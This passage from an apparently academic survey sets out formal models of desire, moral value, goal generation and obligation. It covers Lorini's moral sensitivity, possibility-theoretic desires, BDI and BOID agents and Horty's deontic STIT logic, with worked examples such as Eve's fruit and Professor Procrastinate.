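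The second theorem identifies when desires alone settle a preference, whatever the agent's values. Suppose an agent with sensitivity m desires φ with strength k and ψ with strength g. It prefers φ to ψ if, for every degree h on the scale,

(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g

The slides do not define these strengths either. The theorem holds if the strength of a desire for φ is the pleasantness of the least pleasant φ-world, and if the agent compares φ and ψ by the utility of their worst worlds. The proof then takes three steps:

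1. Every φ-world has a pleasantness of at least k, so its utility is at least (max − m) × k, even if its ideality is 0.
2. Some ψ-world has a pleasantness of exactly g, so its utility is at most (max − m) × g + m × max, which it reaches if its ideality is the maximum.
3. If the first number is larger than the second, the worst ψ-world is worse than every φ-world.

The part of the theorem about values swaps the two weights. An agent that values φ to degree k and ψ to degree g prefers φ if m × k > m × g + (max − m) × h for every h. On a scale from 0 to 10, a desire therefore has to be more than 10m/(10 − m) degrees stronger than its rival to settle the matter, and a value has to be more than 10(10 − m)/m degrees stronger:

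| Sensitivity | Lead a desire needs | Lead a value needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 | Cannot settle it |
| 2 | More than 2.5 | Cannot settle it |
| 4 | More than 6.7 | Cannot settle it |
| 5 | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it |
| 6 | Cannot settle it | More than 6.7 |
| 8 | Cannot settle it | More than 2.5 |
| 10 | Cannot settle it | More than 0 |

Eve desires the forbidden fruit 6 degrees more than the permitted one. At sensitivity 2, she would take it however wrong it was. At sensitivity 4, she would need a lead of 6.7 degrees to do so, and her values therefore determine her choice. At sensitivity 5, even the largest possible lead in pleasantness, 10 degrees, only ties with a lead of 10 degrees in ideality, so neither pleasantness nor ideality can settle a preference regardless of the other.

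### The strength of a desire

The worst-world measure comes from Lorini's work with Didier Dubois and Henri Prade on possibility theory. Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Desires*, give each world w a degree of desirability δ(w) and define the strength of a desire as

Δ(φ) = the lowest δ(w) among the worlds where φ is true

Possibility theorists call Δ a "guaranteed possibility" measure. It follows that a desire for a disjunction is only as strong as the weaker of its parts:

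Δ(φ ∨ ψ) = min(Δ(φ), Δ(ψ))

Suppose somebody desires coffee to degree 7 and tea to degree 4. Her desire for "coffee or tea" has degree 4, the minimum of the two, because she may get tea. By contrast, anybody who believes that there is coffee must believe at least as strongly that there is coffee or tea. If a necessity measure represents belief, the minimum rule applies to "and" instead of "or". New beliefs reduce the set of worlds an agent considers possible, while new desires enlarge the set of worlds it would find satisfactory.

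At least one world must have desirability 0, so that the agent does not desire everything. An agent therefore cannot desire both φ and ¬φ to a positive degree, because any world with desirability 0 satisfies one or the other.

In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade derive the measure from axioms for the relation "at least as desirable as". The relation is transitive and can compare any two formulas. A contradiction is at least as desirable as anything else and strictly more desirable than a tautology. If φ is at least as desirable as ψ, then "φ or χ" is at least as desirable as "ψ or χ". With finitely many worlds, the only numerical measures that match such a relation are guaranteed possibility measures. The key step of the proof is that every consistent formula is exactly as desirable as the worst world where it is true.

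This logic avoids a counterpart of Ross's paradox, since a desire to mail a letter does not imply a desire to mail it or burn it. But it has the reverse problem, because a desire for φ carries over to every more specific situation in which φ holds. Anyone who desires to mail the letter therefore desires at least as much to mail it and burn down the post office. Dubois and colleagues defend the underlying principle with the example of Paul, who likes cheese and likes wine and so likes having both at least as much as having either. They concede that the principle fails if the wine is corked.

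The exception is a more serious problem than they concede. If Paul gets nothing from a world with corked wine, the worst wine-world has degree 0, so by definition he has no desire for wine at all. The same problem arises in another of their examples, in which a woman goes out for sushi, learns that the fish may not be fresh and orders something else, but keeps her taste for sushi. Under the worst-world rule, a single possible world with disgusting sushi would mean that she has no such taste. *Nonmonotonic Desires* addresses such exceptions and concludes that they need a different treatment from exceptions to beliefs, such as penguins as an exception to the belief that birds fly.

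Changes of desire can also have surprising side effects. Suppose Ann desires to stay at home with strength 7 and to drink wine with strength 4, and then acquires a desire of strength 10 to go out. Every world now satisfies a desire of strength 7 or more, so she desires everything to at least that degree. The revision rule of Dubois and colleagues keeps only the old desires that are stronger than 7. Ann loses her desire to stay at home, as she should, but she also loses her desire for wine, although it conflicts with neither of the others.

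If Lorini's 2021 examples are right, this measure fits moral values even worse. It implies that a host who values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob also values inviting both, and that a doctor who values saving each patient also values saving one or the other. In the examples, neither does. Only the example of Mary, who values a return to school with precautions but not a return as such, is consistent with the measure.

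### Conflicts between values and conflicts with desire

Lorini distinguishes moral dilemmas between two moral values from those between a moral value and a desire. A Catholic soldier faces the first kind when he feels obliged to kill his enemies if his country needs it and also feels obliged not to kill anybody. Adam and Eve face the second kind, because they desire the forbidden fruit and have a moral obligation not to eat it.

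Changing an agent's moral sensitivity can resolve Eve's dilemma but not the soldier's. If the soldier finds both options equally unpleasant, the difference in their utility is his moral sensitivity m times the difference in their ideality. Raising m enlarges this difference but doesn't change which option has the higher utility. That depends only on the ideality of each option, and a weighted sum of pleasantness and ideality gives no method for computing ideality from his separate values. The logic of evaluation provides a method, but it would make the soldier's two options incomparable.

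If degrees of value obey the same rule as degrees of desire, the soldier can't value both killing and not killing to a positive degree. He can value both "the country is safe" and "I kill nobody", as long as there is a world of ideality 0 where he kills and the country falls anyway. Eve's case doesn't require such a world because her desires and values belong to different measures, so she can desire the fruit to degree 9 and value not eating it to degree 10.

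Many dilemmas that engineers study resemble the soldier's. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five designs for a rescue robot whose user has told it which victim to save. The robot may find other victims on the way, and it must keep its commitments and respect prohibitions, such as a ban on entering hazardous areas. One design rescues additional victims whenever doing so improves overall utility, even if it breaks a norm. This conflict involves no desires in Lorini's sense, so a setting for moral sensitivity would not help to choose between the designs.

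### Harsanyi's two sources and Sen's ranking of rankings

Lorini follows the economist John Harsanyi in treating desires and moral values as two separate influences on preference. He contrasts this idea with a proposal by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in which a moral value is a ranking of whole preference orderings.

At sensitivity 2, Eve ranks the forbidden fruit first, the permitted fruit second and hunger last. At sensitivity 5, she ranks the permitted fruit first and the forbidden fruit last. In Sen's framework, she can have the first ordering and still rank the second above it. She wants the forbidden fruit but thinks it would be better not to want it. The weighted sum can produce either ordering, but it can't express this judgment because it assigns ideality only to outcomes, not to orderings of outcomes.

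Eve may also admire an ordering that no mixture of her desires and values produces, such as that of an ascetic who prefers hunger to the permitted fruit. With Eve's numbers, no degree of moral sensitivity leads to that preference, because the permitted fruit is as ideal as hunger and more pleasant.

Harsanyi's approach can explain what Eve does, whereas a ranking of orderings does not determine which of them she has. A person may act all her life on an ordering she ranks low. The weighted sum also shows how close a decision is. At sensitivity 4, Eve chooses the permitted fruit, but she would switch if the pleasantness of the forbidden fruit rose from 9 to 10.

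### Adding pleasantness and ideality

The weighted sum, like the averages in the miners' puzzle, depends on the distances between degrees as well as their order. If the pleasantness of the permitted fruit were 1 instead of 3, Eve's desires would rank the three options as before, but at sensitivity 4 she would choose the forbidden fruit, by 54 to 46. The axioms of Dubois and colleagues determine only an order, which any linearly ordered scale would represent equally well, so degrees of desire obtained this way aren't suitable for multiplying and adding.

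Even if distances on each scale are meaningful, someone has to decide how much pleasantness is worth a degree of ideality. In the formula, the choice of endpoints for the two scales determines this, because at sensitivity 5 a difference of 10 in one exactly offsets a difference of 10 in the other. Suppose a designer extends the model to cover murder, gives murder an ideality of 0 and moves the forbidden fruit up to 8. Eve then refuses the fruit only if her sensitivity exceeds 7.5, rather than 3.75 as before. A sensitivity of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning, and nobody can compare the sensitivities of two agents without knowing what the ends of their scales stand for.

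A designer might want a robot that never sacrifices a value to a desire but follows its desires when its values are tied. The weighted sum can't produce this robot with whole numbers from 0 to 10. At sensitivity 9, the largest possible difference in pleasantness contributes 10 points and the smallest difference in ideality only 9, so a desire can still outweigh a value. At sensitivity 10, desires never outweigh values, but they can't break ties either, so Eve becomes indifferent to whether she eats.

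Grandi and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking rather than adding. They insert the agent's desires as one more level in its ranked list of values, at a position set by a "degree of morality". With three levels of values there are four possible positions, and a lower degree places the desires higher. If Eve's desires rank last, she rejects the forbidden fruit and then chooses the permitted one over going hungry. Grandi and colleagues recommend limiting the degrees available to a robot so that its goals can't override its safety values. The drawback of ranking is that the size of a benefit no longer matters across levels, so even the slightest value ranked above the desires overrides all of them.

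*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives each moral consideration its own measure of worth, its own ordering and its own rule for combining worth with probability. Utilitarianism uses real numbers, so harms can be added, but other considerations need not use numbers. The measures therefore don't have to be converted to a common scale. A designer still has to choose a rule for cases where the orderings disagree, as when Eve's desires rank the forbidden fruit first and her values rank it last.

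## How goals are generated

An agent that has desires and moral values must still decide which to pursue. Many logics of agency leave this step out. The best-known family, belief-desire-intention (BDI) logic, builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning and gives an agent beliefs, desires and intentions. Intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who introduced a BDI logic in 1991, worked with goals from the start. Michael Wooldridge later wrote that desires can conflict, but gave them axiom D, which rules conflicts out.

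Axiom D suits goals, because an agent should not pursue both φ and ¬φ, but it doesn't suit desires, which may conflict with each other or concern things the agent believes impossible. A logic that takes a consistent, feasible set of goals as given can be used to check that set, but not to explain why the agent has those goals or how a norm becomes one of them.

Side effects have also been a problem for BDI logics. If goals satisfy a version of axiom K, an agent that has the goal of getting a tooth filled and believes that fillings hurt also has the goal of being in pain.

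### Goals and motivating goals

According to Lorini, an agent has φ as a goal when it prefers φ to ¬φ, other things being equal, and believes φ is possible. "Other things being equal" means that if two situations differ only in whether φ is true, the agent prefers the one where it is. Philosophers call the requirement that the agent believe φ is possible the realism of goals.

Not every goal moves an agent to act. A goal φ is motivating if the agent prefers every situation it envisages where φ is true to every situation it envisages where φ is false. In Lorini's example, Mary wants to buy a Nikon reflex camera and wants to spend no more than 300 euros. At the shop she finds that every Nikon reflex costs more than that. She can still envisage four worlds, but she believes that one of them is impossible:

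| World | Buys a Nikon? | Spends at most 300 euros? | Rank | Believed possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₄ | Yes | Yes | Best | No |
| w₃ | No | Yes | Second | Yes |
| w₁ | Yes | No | Third | Yes |
| w₂ | No | No | Worst | Yes |

Buying a Nikon is a goal because Mary prefers w₄ to w₃ and w₁ to w₂, and believes w₁ is possible. Spending at most 300 euros is also a goal because she prefers w₄ to w₁ and w₃ to w₂, and believes w₃ is possible. Only the spending goal is motivating, so she buys nothing. It is motivating because both worlds where she keeps to her limit are better than both worlds where she exceeds it. The Nikon goal is not, because w₃, where she has no camera, is better than w₁, where she has one.

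The definition implies that motivating goals are always nested, although Lorini does not mention this. Suppose φ and ψ were both motivating, and Mary could envisage one world with only φ and another with only ψ. She would have to prefer the first world to the second because of φ, and the second to the first because of ψ, which is impossible. So of any two motivating goals, one implies the other in every world she envisages. For instance, Mary's other motivating goal is "buy a Nikon or spend at most 300 euros", which is true everywhere except in w₂.

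The definition works less well when the agent envisages more worlds. Lorini includes every world that Mary thinks the laws of nature allow, even one where she is president of France. She can therefore envisage spending nothing and breaking her leg on the way home, which is surely worse than paying 310 euros for a camera and getting home safely. Spending at most 300 euros is then no longer motivating, although nothing relevant to her choice in the shop has changed.

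### Desire activation and norm internalization

In Lorini's account, preferences come from desires and moral values, in proportions that depend on the agent's moral sensitivity. The remaining question is how an agent acquires those desires and values.

He calls the process that generates desires "desire activation". Thirst activates a desire for water because the person has learned from experience that drinking relieves the discomfort. In an artificial agent, the designer specifies the conditions that activate desires.

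Norms enter by a different route, "norm internalization", which has four steps:

1. The agent believes that a group has a norm requiring φ.
2. The agent identifies itself as a member of that group.
3. The agent adopts φ as one of its own moral values.
4. The value strengthens its preference for φ, which can turn φ into a goal.

Lorini treats the first two steps as sufficient for the third. This seems hasty, since a citizen can identify with her country and still consider one of its laws unjust.

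A norm can also produce a goal without becoming a value. Lorini distinguishes norm following, where an agent knows that its action conforms to a norm, from norm compliance, where conforming is its goal. Compliance is ethical if the goal depends on the agent's moral values and opportunistic if it depends on the agent's desires. A diner who would rather eat with her fingers but uses a fork to avoid criticism complies opportunistically. A taxpayer who would still want to pay if she stopped caring about punishment complies ethically. Lorini noted that no formal model captured these distinctions. His account is also informal, and it lets emotions such as fear change an agent's goals.

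### BOID: priorities between components

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture* (2001), gave an agent four components, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if a, then b", and the agent's type depends on how it resolves conflicts between them. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, describe how such an agent generates its goals:

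1. Start with the agent's observations.
2. Find the rules that apply. A rule applies if its condition follows from the current set of statements and the set implies neither its conclusion nor the negation of its conclusion.
3. Add the conclusion of the applicable rule with the highest priority. If several rules tie, make a separate copy of the set for each.
4. Return to step 2 until no rule applies.

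There are 24 ways to rank the four components. Dastani and van der Torre focus on the six that put beliefs first, which they call realistic. An agent that let desires override beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. The letters in an agent's name give the order, so a BIOD agent ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. An agent is "social" if it ranks obligations above desires, "selfish" if it does the reverse, and "stable" if it ranks intentions above desires.

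One of their examples concerns an agent on its way to a conference, with these rules:

| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | The secretary has booked an expensive flight |
| Intention | Attend the conference |
| Obligation | If the flight is expensive, stay in a budget hotel |
| Desire | Stay in a better hotel |

The agent cannot stay in both hotels. A social and a selfish agent reason in the same way until the third round:

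| Round | BIOD (social) | BIDO (selfish) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the expensive flight | Adds the expensive flight |
| 2 | Adds attending the conference | Adds attending the conference |
| 3 | Adds the budget hotel | Adds the better hotel |
| 4 | The desire no longer applies | The obligation no longer applies |

If obligations and desires had equal priority, the agent would have two sets of goals, one for each hotel, and would need another way to choose between them.

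The priorities matter only between rules that apply at the same moment, so a selfish agent can still end up doing its duty. Suppose an agent of type BDOI, which puts intentions last, wants the better hotel only if it attends the conference. It adds the expensive flight first. The set does not yet include attending the conference, so the desire does not apply and the agent adds the obligatory budget hotel. When it later adds attending the conference, the budget hotel already excludes the better one.

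Ranking whole components is also crude, because a selfish agent puts even its weakest desire above its most serious obligation. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing components into parts, so that some obligations rank above some desires and below others. The labels "social" and "selfish" then no longer describe the whole agent. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts revise the architecture so that agents can use abduction, which is reasoning back from a result to what would explain it, to anticipate.

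### Combining three rankings

Dignum and colleagues rank worlds instead of rules. They distinguish obligations, which an agent owes to particular others, from norms, which belong to a whole society. Each agent has three rankings:

- By its desires, a world is better than another if it satisfies every desire that the other satisfies and at least one more.
- By norms, a world is better if it has greater social benefit.
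- By obligations, a world is better if the agent faces a smaller penalty there.

The agent has to combine the three rankings into one before it can choose its goals. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method can do this while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single ranking always decides the result. Another is that the order of any two options in the combined ranking depends only on how the separate rankings order those two.

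Dignum and colleagues consider three ways for an agent to choose when its rankings conflict. The agent can always give one ranking priority, which makes it "dutiful" if obligations come first, "social" if norms do and "hedonistic" if desires do. It can convert all three rankings to a common scale, but they object that fixed weights ignore circumstances, since ten dollars matters less to someone with a higher income. A common scale doesn't require fixed weights, however, because a utility function can make the value of ten dollars depend on income. Finally, the agent can choose whatever comes first in at least two of the three rankings.

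The two-out-of-three rule fails in its own example because each of the three rankings puts a different seller first. A software agent looking for a book ends up committed to paying Amazon $40, a seller on eBay $35 and a broker called El Cheapo $28. Its owner needs one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, so the total cost is $40 with Amazon, $45 with eBay and $38 with El Cheapo. The owner's desire to save money favours El Cheapo, the penalties for breaking the other two commitments favour Amazon, and a norm that public commitments come first favours eBay.

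Comparing the sellers in pairs may not help either. Suppose eBay comes second in the ranking by obligations and El Cheapo comes second in the ranking by norms. Then El Cheapo is above Amazon in two of the three rankings, Amazon is above eBay in two, and eBay is above El Cheapo in two. Whichever seller the agent picks, another is above it in a majority of the rankings.

Dignum and colleagues propose that the agent then work out the consequences of each choice and compare the resulting situations. In the story, the agent also changes its options. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee, discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, which lets it cancel the bid, and then buys from El Cheapo. This removes the conflict without combining the rankings.

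### Sequences of acceptable outcomes

BOID needs separate rules for obligations, desires and intentions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive desires, goals and intentions from a single kind of rule, which lists acceptable outcomes from best to worst. They use defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless a conflicting rule defeats it. Alice's plans for the weekend become:

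Saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". Beliefs and norms then act as filters on the list:

- A desire is any outcome on the list, unless a stronger rule supports its opposite.
- A goal is the most preferred desire on the list.
- An intention is the best outcome that the agent's beliefs do not rule out.
- A social intention is the best outcome that neither its beliefs nor its norms rule out.

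Suppose John is away and a quarantine rule forbids visits to Alice's parents. Alice desires to visit John, to visit her parents and to watch a film. Visiting John is her goal, visiting her parents is her intention, and watching a film is her social intention. Alice decides whether to act on the intention or the social intention, or her designer decides if she is an artificial agent. Governatori and colleagues use "goal" more loosely than Lorini does, since visiting John counts as Alice's goal even though she knows she can't do it. Their intentions must be compatible with the agent's beliefs, so they are closer to goals in Lorini's sense.

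Two lists can conflict. For example, John may be ill, and a second rule may be that Alice should not visit a sick friend or, failing that, should keep the visit short. If neither rule is stronger, she has a desire to visit him and a desire not to, but neither desire is a goal. If the first rule is stronger, her goals are to visit John and to keep the visit short.

The same notation works for obligations that arise from violating another obligation. In the earlier example of the dog and the warning sign, the rule would be "no dog ⊙ warning sign". Given that there is a dog, the logic derives both that there ought to be no dog and that there ought to be a sign. A static ranking of worlds yields only the ban on dogs if the condition leaves out the fact that there is a dog, and input/output logic yields only the duty to put up a sign.

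Beliefs can also transfer a goal from one outcome to another. If the agent has the goal of going to Rome and believes that whoever goes to Rome goes to Italy, it acquires the goal of going to Italy. In the problem of the dentist, the same transfer would give an agent with the goal of getting a tooth filled the goal of being in pain as well. A rule in favour of avoiding pain blocks this transfer unless the belief rule has priority over it. Avoiding pain is itself a goal only if the rule against pain has priority.

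Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute all these attitudes in linear time, so doubling the number of rules and literals roughly doubles the work. A literal is an atomic sentence or its negation. Whenever the algorithm proves or refutes a literal, it simplifies the remaining rules, and it never searches through possible worlds. This is possible because conditions and outcomes must be literals, not complex formulas such as "John is ill or away". Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that translating ordinary descriptions into such rules is hard. The logic also takes the order of each list as given, so it derives Alice's goal of visiting John but not her reason for putting him first.

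### Graded desires and intentions

An ordered list leaves out how much better one outcome is than the next and how likely the agent is to achieve it. Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra developed graded BDI agents, whose beliefs, desires and intentions all have degrees between 0 and 1. Each of these attitudes has its own logic, and "bridge rules" pass conclusions from one logic to another.

The degree of a positive desire measures how much the agent would like φ, and the degree of a negative desire measures how strongly the agent rejects φ. The agent is indifferent to φ if both degrees are 0. Positive desires prompt the agent to look for plans, and negative desires exclude plans with effects that the agent wants to avoid.

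The strength of an intention depends on the plan as well as the desire. It rises with the benefit of reaching the goal and with the agent's belief that the plan will work, and it falls as the cost rises. A simple function with these properties is

strength = belief × (benefit + 1 − cost) / 2

Suppose a traveller would like a mountain holiday more than a beach holiday, but the mountain trip costs more and bad weather may spoil it:

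| Plan | Benefit | Belief that it will work | Cost | Strength of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.455 |
| Beach | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

The traveller forms the intention to go to the beach, although the desire for the mountains is stronger. A designer can create different types of agent by changing the weights. If benefit counts for nine tenths of the total in brackets and cheapness for one tenth, the strengths become about 0.60 for the mountains and 0.56 for the beach, so the traveller goes to the mountains.

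The calculation multiplies and averages, and degrees of desire may not contain enough information for that. For positive desires, Casali and colleagues use the same minimum rule as Dubois and colleagues. That rule only requires the degrees to be ordered, so using it doesn't justify the arithmetic. Somebody also has to decide how much benefit is worth how much cost.

### Computing attitudes from a belief base

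de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, start from a list of formulas that the agent explicitly believes, its belief base, and compute its other attitudes from that list. Two special atomic sentences, goodᵢ and badᵢ, mean that agent i receives a reward or a punishment. If the base contains "α → goodᵢ", then α belongs to the agent's base of appetitive desires. If it contains "α → badᵢ", then α belongs to its base of aversive desires. The agent considers a state possible if all its explicit beliefs are true there. It finds a state attractive if at least one of its appetitive desires is true there, and repulsive if at least one of its aversive desires is.

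An agent is "realistically attracted" to φ if every φ-state that it considers possible is attractive, and "realistically repelled" by φ if every such state is repulsive. These two notions yield four attitudes:

| | Repelled by φ | Not repelled by φ |
|---|---|---|
| **Attracted to φ** | Ambivalent | Motivated |
| **Not attracted to φ** | Demotivated | Indifferent |

An agent prefers φ to ψ if φ motivates it and ψ does not, or if ψ demotivates it and φ does not. An agent that believes φ impossible is ambivalent about φ, because there are no possible φ-states to check. A fact can therefore motivate an agent realistically only if the agent believes it possible, which is also true of goals in Lorini's sense.

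In their example, a mother wants her son Bob to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying will make him tired, that being tired is bad, that crêpes are good and that losing his television time is bad. His mother can threaten to ban television if he doesn't tidy up, promise crêpes if he does, or convince him that tidying need not be tiring. A threat or promise adds a conditional to Bob's belief base, and the reassurance removes one. The definitions give these results:

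| What the mother says | Bob's attitude to tidying | Bob's attitude to not tidying | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Demotivated | Indifferent | Not tidying |
| Threat | Demotivated | Demotivated | Neither |
| Promise | Ambivalent | Indifferent | Neither |
| Reassurance | Indifferent | Indifferent | Neither |
| Threat and promise | Ambivalent | Demotivated | Tidying |
| Threat and reassurance | Indifferent | Demotivated | Tidying |
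| Promise and reassurance | Motivated | Indifferent | Tidying |

So any two of the three speech acts are enough to reverse Bob's preference. The formal version of the example needs a small correction. It allows Bob's belief base to contain only his initial beliefs, so no state represents him as having accepted the threat or the promise, and the claim about any two speech acts is vacuously true. Adding the two conditionals to his permitted vocabulary gives the results in the table.

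The preference relation has only three levels. Whatever motivates the agent is at the top, whatever demotivates it is at the bottom, and everything else is in between. Bob therefore can't prefer one motivating option to another. De Lima and colleagues plan to add degrees of motivation.

Their logic has a sound and complete axiom system. Model checking, which means testing whether a formula is true in a given model, is PSPACE-complete. It takes only polynomial time for the logics of knowledge described earlier, but the input for those logics lists every world. This logic's input is one state and a finite vocabulary for each agent, which can be exponentially shorter. For example, a Kripke model of a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50 has about 5.5 × 10²³ worlds, too many to list.

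De Lima and colleagues translate each model-checking problem into a quantified Boolean formula, which is a propositional formula with "for all" and "there is" applied to truth values. A solver then evaluates the formula without listing the states. They tested the method on a version of Bob's example with several children, each of whom would rather have help than tidy up alone:

| Children | States in the model | Time in seconds |
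|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁸ | 0.07 |
| 20 | 2³⁶⁰ | 0.57 |
| 60 | 2¹⁰⁸⁰ | 5.67 |

These times were measured on a laptop. The program covers only the part of the language without belief change, so it can verify what the children prefer but not the effect their mother's words would have.

Desires and beliefs are separate attitudes in Lorini's 2017 account, but in the 2024 framework a desire is a belief about what brings a reward, a view that the philosopher David Lewis criticised. The framework has no moral values, so a norm can affect an agent's preferences only through the agent's beliefs about reward and punishment. This amounts to opportunistic compliance. To represent a taxpayer who would pay without the threat of punishment, a designer would have to add another special atom, for what the agent considers morally good.

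## Agency, what an agent ought to do, and responsibility

The operators covered so far express what an agent knows, values, wants and intends, but not what it does. STIT logic, which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed, adds an operator for action, "the agent sees to it that".

### Choices in branching time

*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) sets out the standard version. Time is a tree of moments that branches only towards the future, and a history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories through that moment into separate groups. Choosing limits the future to one group, but the agent doesn't control which history in that group comes about. An agent cannot yet choose between histories that separate only later, and every combination of choices by different agents must be possible.

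What an agent does at a moment depends on which history unfolds, so a formula is true or false at a moment m and a history h together:

[i]φ is true at m and h if and only if φ is true at m and h′ for every history h′ in the same choice as h.

The formula □φ means that φ is settled, that is, true on every history through m, and ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one such history.

Suppose two robots each decide whether to clear a blocked path, and one robot is enough to clear it. If both choose to clear it, each sees to it that the path is clear, because each one's choice guarantees this whatever the other does. Neither sees to it that both choose to clear it. If only the second robot chooses to clear it, the path is clear, but the first has not seen to it that the path is clear.

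Under this definition, an agent sees to everything that is settled, including that 2 + 2 = 4. The "deliberative" version therefore adds the condition that φ could have been false, and is written [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. Horty builds his theory of obligation on the simpler operator.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Horty gives each history a number that measures how good it is overall, not how much any agent likes it. If there are finitely many histories, φ ought to be the case when it is true on all the best ones. An obvious way to express "i ought to see to it that φ" is then O[i]φ, which reads "it ought to be that i sees to it that φ".

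This definition distinguishes what ought to be the case from what an agent ought to do. In an example from *Session 10*, a set of online course notes, Albert deserves to win a medal but cannot guarantee that he will. It ought to be that he wins, but it is not the case that he ought to see to it that he wins. He ought to see to it that he does his best.

The definition goes wrong when an agent can gamble five dollars or keep them:

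| Choice | Value if the bet wins | Value if the bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 5 | 5 |

On the best history, the agent gambles and wins. On that history it sees to it that it gambles, so by the definition it ought to gamble. The histories where it gambles and loses don't affect this result, so gambling would still be obligatory if losing had a value of minus one million.

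### Dominance between choices

Horty solves this by ranking choices instead of histories. In the simplest ranking, one choice is better than another if each of its histories is at least as good as every history of the other, and the reverse does not hold. Neither choice is better in the gambling example, so the agent is obligated neither to gamble nor to keep the money.

But this ranking is too cautious when the outcome depends on another agent. In Ramírez Abarca's example, Nikolai and Dolokhov each place a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and the house pays according to the combination:

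| | Dolokhov: heads | Dolokhov: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Nikolai: heads** | 10 | 5 |
| **Nikolai: tails** | 9 | 4 |

Heads can lead to 5 and tails can lead to 9, so the simple ranking does not put heads above tails. Yet Nikolai does better with heads whatever Dolokhov does. Horty therefore compares the choices one column at a time:

- A choice weakly dominates another if, for each combination of choices by the other agents, all its histories are at least as good as all of the other's.
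- It strongly dominates the other if, in addition, the other does not weakly dominate it.
- A choice is optimal if no choice strongly dominates it.
- If i has finitely many choices, i ought to see to it that φ if and only if every optimal choice guarantees φ.

Heads gives 10 instead of 9 in the first column and 5 instead of 4 in the second. It is Nikolai's only optimal choice, so he ought to place his coin heads up.

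The columns have to be independent of Nikolai's choice. *Session 10* illustrates this with a student for whom slacking is worth 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail, while studying is worth 4 and 0. If the chance of passing is 80 per cent after studying and 10 per cent after slacking, studying has the higher expected value, 3.2 against 2.4. Slacking would still dominate if we used "pass" and "fail" as columns, because that comparison ignores the effect of studying on the chance of passing. Other agents' simultaneous choices can serve as columns because STIT logic assumes that they are independent.

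A drawback is that the obligation depends on what the modeller counts as an agent. If a machine tossed the second coin and the model did not include the machine as an agent, there would be only one column. Nikolai would then have no obligation to choose heads, although his options and their outcomes would be the same.

According to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), Horty's logic has become the most widely studied logic of obligation in the STIT family. Yuko Murakami gave it a sound and complete axiom system in 2004, and *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) restated its semantics with ordinary accessibility relations.

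### Two drivers and moral luck

Two drivers are heading towards each other on a narrow road. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. For each driver, swerving is better if the other stays on course, and staying on course is better if the other swerves. Neither choice dominates, so neither driver has an obligation to swerve or an obligation to stay on course.

Pigozzi and van der Torre contrast this result with what Horty calls the orthodox "ought", which evaluates a choice given what the other agent actually does. If both drivers stay on course, each ought to have swerved, and if both swerve, each ought to have stayed. Whether an act is right can therefore depend on what somebody else does at that moment, which is a case of moral luck. Horty regards the orthodox "ought" as looking back on a choice and the dominance "ought" as looking forward to one. A driver in hospital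 may rightly regret staying on course, but he is not to blame for it, because swerving could also have led to a collision.

The definition of dominance also applies to groups. Together, the drivers ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves, but they can fail to do so without either violating an individual obligation. A group can also fulfil its obligation while its members violate theirs. In an example from *Session 10*, Rick and Morty are going to a party, and the host will be satisfied if at least one of them brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer. Each ought to bring wine, because only wine guarantees that the host will be satisfied whatever the other brings. If Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, they violate both individual obligations but fulfil the group's.

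### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example concerns a choice that depends on the agent's own later behaviour. Professor Procrastinate has an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. Horty assigns these values:

| Does he accept? | Does he write the review? | Value |
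|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 4 |

Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he could accept and write the review, whereas actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he would not write it if he accepted. Horty obtains the possibilist answer by ranking strategies, which specify a choice at each moment the agent may reach. "Accept, then write" has a value of 10 and dominates every other strategy, so he ought to accept.

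To represent actualism, Horty considers only the first choice. Accepting leads to a value of 10 or 0 and declining to 5 or 4, so neither dominates. This removes the obligation to accept, but actualists also say that the agent ought to decline. To get that result, we have to delete the history on which the agent accepts and writes the review. Accepting is then worth 0, and declining dominates it.

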